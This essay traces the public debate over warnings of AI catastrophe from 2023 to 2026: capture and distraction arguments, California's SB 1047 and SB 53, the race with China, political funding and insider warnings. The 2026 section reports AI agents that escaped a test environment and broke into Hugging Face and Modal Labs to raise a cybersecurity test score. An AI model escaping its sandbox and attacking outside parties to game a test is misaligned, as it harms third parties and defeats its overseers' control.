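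Some researchers who worked on AI's present harms did not accept that they had to choose between addressing those harms and addressing future risks. Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to Biden, signed a statement on AI harms with Gebru in June 2023. According to VentureBeat, she also cited a working group she belonged to, which held that present harms and uncertain future ones both needed urgent attention. In July, Fortune (2023) reported on British technology professionals who played down the threat to humanity but still called for strong regulation.

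### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product could end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful. In the Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), columnist Brian Merchant argues that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI serves as marketing. The article also quotes technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who noted that the Center for AI Safety did not make clear who funded it. Kantrowitz recalled that Facebook once asked for regulation and gained a say when legislators wrote the rules.

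*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways that talk of AI risk can benefit companies. It can make their technology sound sophisticated, attract staff and investors, and suggest to politicians that only the companies understand the danger. It also helps news outlets attract attention. Academics who speak in good faith may therefore help companies whose conduct they dislike.

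Advertising is a weaker explanation for the whole campaign than for Altman's part in it. Most companies do not tell customers that their product might kill them, and Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry always played down the chance of disaster. Frightening investors about a product also invites lawsuits and legislation. A company might accept those risks if it expected to control the legislation, so the advertising theory is strongest when combined with the capture theory.

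### Motive, effect and truth

The accusations combine claims about why people gave a warning with claims about the warning's effects. Neither kind of claim is about how likely a catastrophe is. "Altman wants licences to keep out competitors" is about a motive, and internal documents or a record of saying one thing in public and another to legislators could support it. "Talk of extinction takes attention away from discrimination" is about an effect, and it could be true even if every signatory were sincere. Testing it would require measuring attention, funding or legislation.

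The most common replies concern motive. Many of the people who signed the May statement had nothing to sell. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, count more than 100 professors of AI among them, and Hinton had given up his job at Google. Andreessen's remark about grants applies to some campaigners but not to a tenured professor who would have lost nothing by keeping quiet. Even so, the signatories' independence does not answer Nature's objection that the debate helps technology companies, because it could have that effect whatever their motives.

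The fear is also older than the companies. The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, and his former colleague I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine could design ever more intelligent machines. Altman had not yet co-founded OpenAI when he made the remark that Blumenthal later quoted. In a 2016 survey that Critch and Krueger quote, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run result of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time. Frontier labs therefore did not invent the danger in 2023, though a company can still exploit an existing fear.

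Finally, a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. People who distrusted chief executives' warnings about AI could turn to independent experts, but those experts disagreed, and knowing the executives' motives could not show which experts were right.

### Huw Price's answer to Nature

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, was the most persistent critic of the *Nature* editorial. He first replied in July 2023 in *Nature and the Machines*, written with the historian Matthew Connelly. He then generalized the reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

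Price illustrates this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers estimated the rate at about 1 in 100. Price suggests a stricter comparison, commercial aviation, for a technology that might threaten everyone. There are about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights, which he treats as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

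The two sides therefore have unequal burdens of proof. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Someone who wants to set aside a warning of extinction needs to be extremely confident, and Price thought *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be that confident. They had nonetheless called the warnings "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. Martin found a similar dispute over nuclear winter, in which the advocates thought it enough to show that a catastrophe might happen.

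Price considers the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could block anything by describing a large enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. This reply depends on trusting the experts' personal estimates, but the *Challenger* engineers' estimates were personal too. Price was not neutral, since he had been academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk and had signed the 2015 letter.

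Price's principle is a convincing reason to investigate a warning, but it is much less useful for choosing a remedy. If a government's response to AI could itself cause a disaster, for example by provoking a war or giving one company unchecked power, that danger meets the same low bar for investigation. *Nature* raised such a danger when it claimed that doomsday talk encourages an arms race, and Price did not refute that claim by showing that extinction deserves attention. He agreed with the editors that present harms matter, and wanted the same institutions to deal with both those harms and the risk of extinction.

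### Testing the distraction thesis step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction thesis as a formal argument. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they promote self-regulation, turns companies' public statements towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

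Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of these steps. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down. Politicians continued to act on present harms. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California passed laws on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. The researchers also cited evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as the debate about extinction spread, and that ethics organisations continued to receive funding.

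They concede that the two concerns sometimes compete. Money spent on removing prejudice from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 and March 2023 letters, so their examples are worth checking. Most are easy to confirm from public records.

A more serious problem is that several of their findings show only a lack of evidence for the thesis, not evidence against it. Interest in present harms could have grown after 2022 because many more people were using AI, and it might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Comparing the years before and after ChatGPT cannot separate the effect of wider AI use from the effect of extinction warnings, so other researchers ran experiments.

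## 2024 and 2025: the California safety bill, the race with China and the organised opposition

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the first serious American attempt to write warnings about catastrophic AI risk into binding law. According to a California State Senate analysis, its co-sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a youth group called Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, which committed its signatories to no specific action, the bill set out duties and penalties, so companies and experts had to say which rules they would accept.

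### What SB 1047 required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also applied to modified versions if the modification alone cost more than $10 million. Developers of such models had to:

- protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down, before they started training it;
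- write, publish and follow a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities;
- keep any model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm";
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general.

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers were not responsible if the dangerous information was already reasonably accessible elsewhere.

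Legislators weakened the bill in August 2024. They dropped a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement for companies to certify their safety under penalty of perjury. As Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reports, they also barred the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, though the state could still ask a company to stop a dangerous operation.

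### Experts for and against the bill

The bill's supporters could cite experts without exaggerating their views. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it had no licensing system and let companies assess their own risks. They complained that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. They admitted that the nature and timing of the danger were uncertain, but thought it probable and serious enough to justify testing.

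Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed the bill in a commentary for *Fortune*. Li (2024) argued that it would make developers liable for misuse they could not predict, and would hurt universities and open-source projects. Andrew Ng told *Fortune* that some proposals for regulating AI were sensible but that the bill was not one of them. Lovely (2024) reported in *The Nation* that Yann LeCun had asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry.

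Journalists and politicians could fairly say that the experts were divided, but the experts disagreed about two different things. LeCun thought the danger was overblown. Li argued in her article that the bill would do more harm than good, which is a judgement about law, investment and research funding. She did not dispute that AI might cause a catastrophe. Bengio and Hinton also went beyond their field when they predicted that start-ups would stay in California. In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) expressed respect for Li's work in his reply to her and called the bill a "light touch" first step.

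Some of the argument was about what the bill said. Li warned that a compulsory "kill switch" would frighten programmers away from open models, because the models they built on might be deleted. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, complained on 2 August that the shutdown duty covered all large models, including those outside the developer's control. The final text limits the duty to models and copies the developer still controls, so it would not cover downloaded copies. The psychologist and AI commentator Gary Marcus told Li in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that her account did not fit his understanding of the bill. Li's point about liability was stronger, because a company that published a model could still be held responsible for some of what strangers did with it, and might decide not to publish.

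The dissenters also had commercial interests. Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million, as Fortune noted, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its main investors. LeCun worked for Meta. Elon Musk called the decision "a tough call" but backed the bill, according to KQED, although it would have applied to his own AI company.

### How politicians used the disagreement

The California Chamber of Commerce publicised Li's article a day after it appeared. Its headline, *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, used a nickname that many of her admirers use. A later California State Assembly analysis introduced Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI". Such titles present both experts as authorities but give readers no reason to trust one over the other.

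Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and Fortune reported that she and her colleagues sided with Li. Pelosi said she wanted small entrepreneurs and universities to dominate AI instead of the largest technology companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI had also criticised the bill.

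Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, relied most heavily on research. In a letter published by the House Science Committee (2024), she contrasted "hypothetical existential risks" with discrimination, misinformation and other harms AI already causes. She wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who had concluded that existing research was insufficient to measure how much extra risk open models create. That gap is a good reason to do more research, but it does not show that the risk is small.

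Twelve days later, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat, repeated the pattern in a letter (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They said a statistical analysis had "debunked" claims that language models were showing sparks of general intelligence. The analysis argued that sudden jumps in ability often came from how researchers scored the tests. This left open the possibility that models were improving steadily. The letter also cited testimony by Emily Bender to support its case against the bill, which most AI companies opposed, although Bender's distraction thesis was an argument for regulating those companies more strictly.

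Lofgren and Eshoo also had better arguments. The tests and standards the bill relied on were immature, and a state law could not stop someone from publishing a dangerous model elsewhere. But no bill could have satisfied the capture accusation as they used it. By their reasoning, the cost of complying would crush small companies, and a bill that applied only to large companies might let those companies take control of the regulator.

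KQED reported that prominent industry figures fighting the bill were dismissing safety concerns as science fiction, though many of them had previously raised such concerns themselves. The four professors replied that if the harm could never happen, companies should not mind being accountable for preventing it.

### Newsom's veto and the second bill

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the warning. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected to the remedy on several grounds:

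- Size was a poor measure of danger, because small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, and a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security.
- The bill applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for the most basic tasks.
- Any framework should rest on empirical evidence about where AI systems and their abilities are heading.

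The first objection supports a broader law and the second a narrower one. The two objections are consistent if regulators can assess each use of AI separately, but that is hard with a general-purpose model, which anyone can ask to write a recipe or plan an attack. According to the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill for going both too far and not far enough.

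The veto message also includes some evidence against the distraction thesis. In vetoing the bill on catastrophic risk, Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI in the previous 30 days. The legislature had spent months arguing about catastrophe and had still passed laws on present harms.

Newsom then asked Li to help lead a group that would advise on new rules. She and two co-chairs, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, published their final report in June 2025. They recommended a policy of "trust, but verify" and endorsed no particular bill. Wiener nonetheless cited the group when he promoted his next proposal, SB 53. His press release, on the California State Senate website, described Li as the "godmother of AI". Within a year both opponents and supporters of Wiener's legislation had used her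 name, though the supporters were promoting a version he had changed to fit her group's advice.

SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers choose their own standards but must report critical incidents to the state. The bill also gives legal protection to employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

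### Did the companies that warned want binding rules?

In 2023 critics accused the frontier labs of using fear to get rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, told TheWrap that "doomers" might be helping large companies without meaning to. The California bills tested this theory, because if it was right, the labs should have welcomed strict rules, especially any that applied to small developers.

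OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences, but in August 2024 OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, which required no licence. The company wrote that frontier AI was a matter of national security and that Congress should regulate it. It supported three federal bills, none of which would have stopped it from releasing anything. One would have formally backed the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models with the companies' cooperation, and the others would have funded research resources and education.

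In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership, although he had proposed something close to such a requirement two years earlier.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. In July 2024 it refused to support SB 1047 without changes (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted legislators to drop the proposed regulator, let companies write their own safety protocols, and punish them mainly after a catastrophe. It also asked for 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, and for narrower protection for whistleblowers. But it also asked for a power to raise the threshold so that the law would cover fewer models, whereas a company trying to burden start-ups would have asked for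 a lower threshold.

Legislators accepted many of these changes. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain and still had objections. A year later it endorsed SB 53, contrasting that bill's disclosure rules with what it called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

The third test was federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. More than 30 California legislators from both parties protested, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, opposed the clause in the *New York Times* and called for a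 national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause on 1 July.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Federal pre-emption in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse; asked California to accept federal or European safety commitments instead | Wanted relief from state laws |
| Google | Wrote to Wiener with concerns | Did not endorse | Wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models |
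| Anthropic | Opposed the early version, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | Opposed the ten-year ban; preferred a federal standard |
| Meta | Wrote to Wiener with concerns | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it | Criticised a "patchwork" of state laws |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Supported |

The 2023 version of the accusation therefore fits OpenAI's licensing proposal but not its later conduct. OpenAI and Google opposed or resisted the binding rules on offer, alongside investors who had accused the labs of wanting such rules. Lovely describes the industry's leaders as saying they want regulation until someone tries to regulate them. OpenAI's preference for federal law may have been sincere, and there are good arguments for it. But Congress had passed no such law, so in practice the company was choosing to have no binding rules for now. Under Wei and colleagues'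 test, a lack of rules can also count as capture.

Anthropic supported binding rules, and it had something to gain from them. SB 53 required its large competitors to do roughly what Anthropic already did voluntarily. In its 2024 letter, the company had complained that some developers had no safety policy and that others were vague about theirs. Any advantage was mostly over large rivals, since SB 53's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that feared catastrophe but distrusted regulators would have lobbied much as Anthropic did in July 2024, but so would one that wanted credit for supporting regulation while giving up little. Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban is better evidence of sincerity, because it risked angering an administration that was also a customer.

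### From Aschenbrenner's essay to a "Manhattan Project" for AI

Politicians who opposed SB 1047 often mentioned China. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that America's lead was "by no means guaranteed". Andreessen Horowitz said Chinese companies were catching up fast, so this was the worst time to burden American ones. In these letters China was a reason to avoid regulation, but a former OpenAI researcher had recently linked it much more closely to the danger of AI itself.

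Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the OpenAI team that studied how to control systems smarter than people until the company dismissed him in April 2024. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Automated researchers, he wrote, might then make a decade of progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence. He thought that controlling such systems reliably was an unsolved technical problem, but probably a solvable one.

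Aschenbrenner argued for a race on safety grounds. He reasoned that a rushed developer would cut corners on safety, and that the United States would have to rush if China were only months behind. A lead of a year or two would let it slow down at the most dangerous moment. He therefore wanted the labs to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and he expected the government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028. He thought that once the United States was clearly ahead, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses. He had also founded an investment firm that would profit if AI advanced as he predicted.

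In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners defined as AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental task. They proposed long-term contracts for AI and data centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the supplies these companies needed.

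The documents do not establish that Aschenbrenner's essay influenced the Commission, though the sequence suggests it. The essay was widely read in Washington that summer, he had compared the coming project with the Manhattan Project, and the Commission made a similar proposal five months later. But the recommendation does not mention him, and the comparison was already common. Altman had likened OpenAI to the Manhattan Project in 2019. The Commission had also been warning Congress about China for two decades and did not need the essay to prompt another warning.

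Aschenbrenner wanted a lead in the race to AGI partly to buy time for safety. The Commission's recommendation calls for getting to AGI first but includes no plan for controlling it. Whether or not the commissioners borrowed from him, their proposal omits the safety concern that was his main reason for thinking the winner would need to slow down.

The proposal also assumed that there was a race to win. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics answered that the Commission offered little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing AGI in particular, rather than useful AI in general. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would alarm China and might provoke sabotage or worse. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, and Alexandr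 Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They took the danger as seriously as Aschenbrenner did, and for that reason rejected the crash programme in favour of mutual deterrence and strict control of advanced chips.

### What the companies asked for in China's name

In February 2025 the White House invited proposals for a national AI plan, less than two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised American investors with a cheap and capable model. Companies drew very different conclusions from the same rival:

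- OpenAI asked for protection from burdensome state laws, which it said would benefit China, and for the right to train models on copyrighted work. Without that right, it wrote, the race was "effectively over".
- Anthropic asked for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, better security at the labs and more government testing of models for threats to national security.
- Meta and Andreessen Horowitz argued that America should promote its own open models, so that the world would not build on Chinese ones.
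- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued during 2025 that export controls had failed and had encouraged Chinese competitors.

Each of these remedies suited the company that proposed it. OpenAI faced lawsuits from authors and newspapers, Anthropic competed with Chinese labs and sold no chips, and Nvidia wanted its Chinese customers back. This doesn't refute any of the remedies, and many people with no commercial interest in chip controls supported them. But the remedies conflict, so "China is catching up" is not enough to justify any one of them.

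### The new administration and AI safety

On 11 February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety but about AI opportunity, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He also raised the accusation of regulatory capture, saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether it would benefit them or the incumbent. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

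The question is a good one, but by then it applied to few requests, because the largest companies were mostly asking the administration for fewer rules. Vance's view was less dismissive than the speech suggested. In a May interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said he had read *AI 2027*, a recent forecast of AI catastrophe. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. For him, as in the example of two rival countries, the decision depended on what the rival would do.

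David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, made the charge more specific. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people today with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and usually finds only clothes on a chair. But Clark thought that AI systems, seen in the light, were real and mysterious creatures. He pointed to signs that they were becoming aware of their own situation, and to AI's growing part in building its successors. He expected AI to keep improving and said he was "deeply afraid". He wanted the public to force companies, including his own, to share what they knew about jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems.

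Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. In a later statement, Amodei listed Anthropic's government contracts, repeated its preference for a national standard, and noted that SB 53 exempted smaller companies from its main duties.

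Sacks was right that Anthropic was frightening people while it lobbied for state rules. But the rules it had endorsed in California placed little burden on start-ups. He also overstated Anthropic's importance. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025, many about deepfakes, children, hiring and health insurance, subjects on which Anthropic had not led. Sacks had financial interests too, since he kept investments in technology companies under an ethics waiver. The dispute did not address Clark's factual claims.

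### Political funds and the December order

By then investors were organising to influence elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million in initial commitments. Its organisers said they would support candidates who favoured innovation and a national framework over a patchwork of state laws. They modelled it on Fairshake, a fund through which cryptocurrency companies had spent heavily in the 2024 elections. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president were now funding the same campaign, although in 2023 Andreessen had accused the frontier labs of seeking a cartel.

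In November the organisers named their first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a safety bill similar to Wiener's. Meta set up separate funds to support state candidates friendly to AI. Two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, announced a rival group, Public First, to back candidates who wanted safeguards. Both sides spent heavily in the 2026 elections.

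Leading the Future partly fits Baum's 2018 forecast about organised scepticism. Its donors had the money and motive to fund such scepticism, but its public argument was mostly about jobs, innovation and China. It could try to keep catastrophic risk out of legislation without persuading voters that catastrophe was impossible.

Congress again failed to agree on pre-emption in the autumn, so on 11 December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list risked losing some federal broadband money. A draft leaked in November had criticised SB 53 as based on speculation about catastrophe. The signed order named only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example. Trump also used the order to call for a federal bill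 that would leave states free to protect children. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned in January 2026.

### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

Opposition to the companies also crossed party lines. On 22 October 2025, a week after Sacks attacked Anthropic, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people eventually signed it.

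Hinton, Bengio and Russell were among the first to sign, as were Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Signatories from the other side of politics included Susan Rice, who had served in the Obama and Biden administrations, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland with roots in the Labour Party. A retired chairman of the American joint chiefs of staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI and Prince Harry also signed.

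The statement's preamble listed economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, threats to national security and possible extinction, so that someone worried about only one of these could sign. Bannon had campaigned against the ten-year ban on state laws that summer and attacked AI as a project of technology billionaires that would take ordinary people's jobs. Bengio wanted scientists to learn how to build systems that could not harm people, and the public to have a greater say. Prince Harry wrote that AI should serve humanity, not replace it. Military and diplomatic figures had reason to worry about an uncontrolled race between states.

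The signatories did not fully agree on the remedy either. Russell said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Someone who believed that no machine should ever surpass people could sign the same statement and hope its conditions would never be met. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. The text left open who would measure consensus, how anyone would enforce a ban in China, and how scientists could show that superintelligence was safe before anyone had built it.

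Unlike the extinction statement, it asked companies to stop doing something. OpenAI and Meta had both said they were working towards superintelligence. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

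## 2026 in the United States: warnings from inside the AI companies become an election issue

Until 2026, Americans arguing about AI catastrophe could cite little more than forecasts and laboratory tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the agents also attacked a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Nobody had asked them to attack either company. Huamani reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic announced break-ins by their own models about a week apart, and that both companies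 paused some tests while they added monitoring.

The attack on Hugging Face hurt no one and did little economic damage. It showed that AI agents could work together against targets nobody had chosen, but not how likely a more capable system would be to do the same on a far larger scale, so it did not settle the existing disagreement about the danger.

Sam Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had not signed the 2023 call for a pause.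 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed. Semafor reports that he was surprised to find the debate "so filled with doom" and did not want superintelligence restricted to a few institutions.

Anthropic assured Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented its three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Casar wrote that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while Anthropic withheld the logs, and he asked for evidence by 15 September.

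By then senior people at OpenAI were also asking for restraint. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 superintelligence statement as too vague, now worked for OpenAI and wrote that a real loss of control was possible "if we do not act". *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) sets these appeals beside the Trump administration's answer, the race argument, which a Treasury official put plainly: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

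### What Coxon and Hubinger said

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September he resigned and posted his reasons on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that senior colleagues expressed more fear in private than in the press. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

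Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried.

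Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces all three researchers' statements and describes them as warnings that AI could destroy humans "this decade". But Coxon was referring to the period up to 2030, and Hubinger to the period up to 2036. Hubinger was also talking about future systems. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he called the risk from existing models "low".

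Coxon's main claim was about what AI developers believe, and it was well supported, since several of them confirmed it under their own names within a day. Their belief is weaker evidence about AI itself. Employees of the frontier labs are worth listening to because they see models weeks before the public does, and early training data on future models months in advance. But many people join Anthropic's safety teams because they already fear AI, so agreement among them is less informative than agreement among people who started with different opinions.

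The warning spread further than the researchers' reservations. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview published the next day, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the race's later effects, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also thought that people inside the company were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China, and that this fear helped justify pressing on. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarizes his view that the safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

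He asked other researchers to consider whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and to use the moment to demand different conditions. The Turkish news site Harici, summarizing his posts in *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*, reports that he also thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements among American labs more feasible, and that a temporary moratorium on advancing capabilities might be worth considering.

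Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised Coxon for offering the public nothing to act on. Coxon proposed no legislation, named no project to shut down and published no documents, though Gizmodo notes that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, predicted that such general alarm would lead to "terrible policy". The lack of remedies matters more than the lack of documents for how his warning is used, because it left politicians free to supply remedies of their own.

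### Why this warning reached so many people

Within two days, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with the response to two similar resignations. Jan Leike's complaint about safety at OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Both men had worked on safety, and Leike had led a team, whereas Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months.

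Lichtenberg's main explanation is that many Americans had meanwhile turned against AI for other reasons. Most people now opposed data centres near their homes, largely because of electricity prices. In the first quarter of the year, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

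He also suggests an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it from someone else. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was more likely to be right than Leike, though legislators who count views may treat it as such.

The number in Hubinger's post caused particular trouble. Researchers use "p(doom)" for their personal probability of an AI catastrophe, but they don't all mean the same catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20% referred to extinction, while Amodei's 25% referred to things going "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a lab 10% can express enormous uncertainty, but that passengers would not board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety gave such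 odds for its next aircraft. Even as an expression of ignorance, such a probability is far too high when everyone could die, as Huw Price had argued in his reply to *Nature*.

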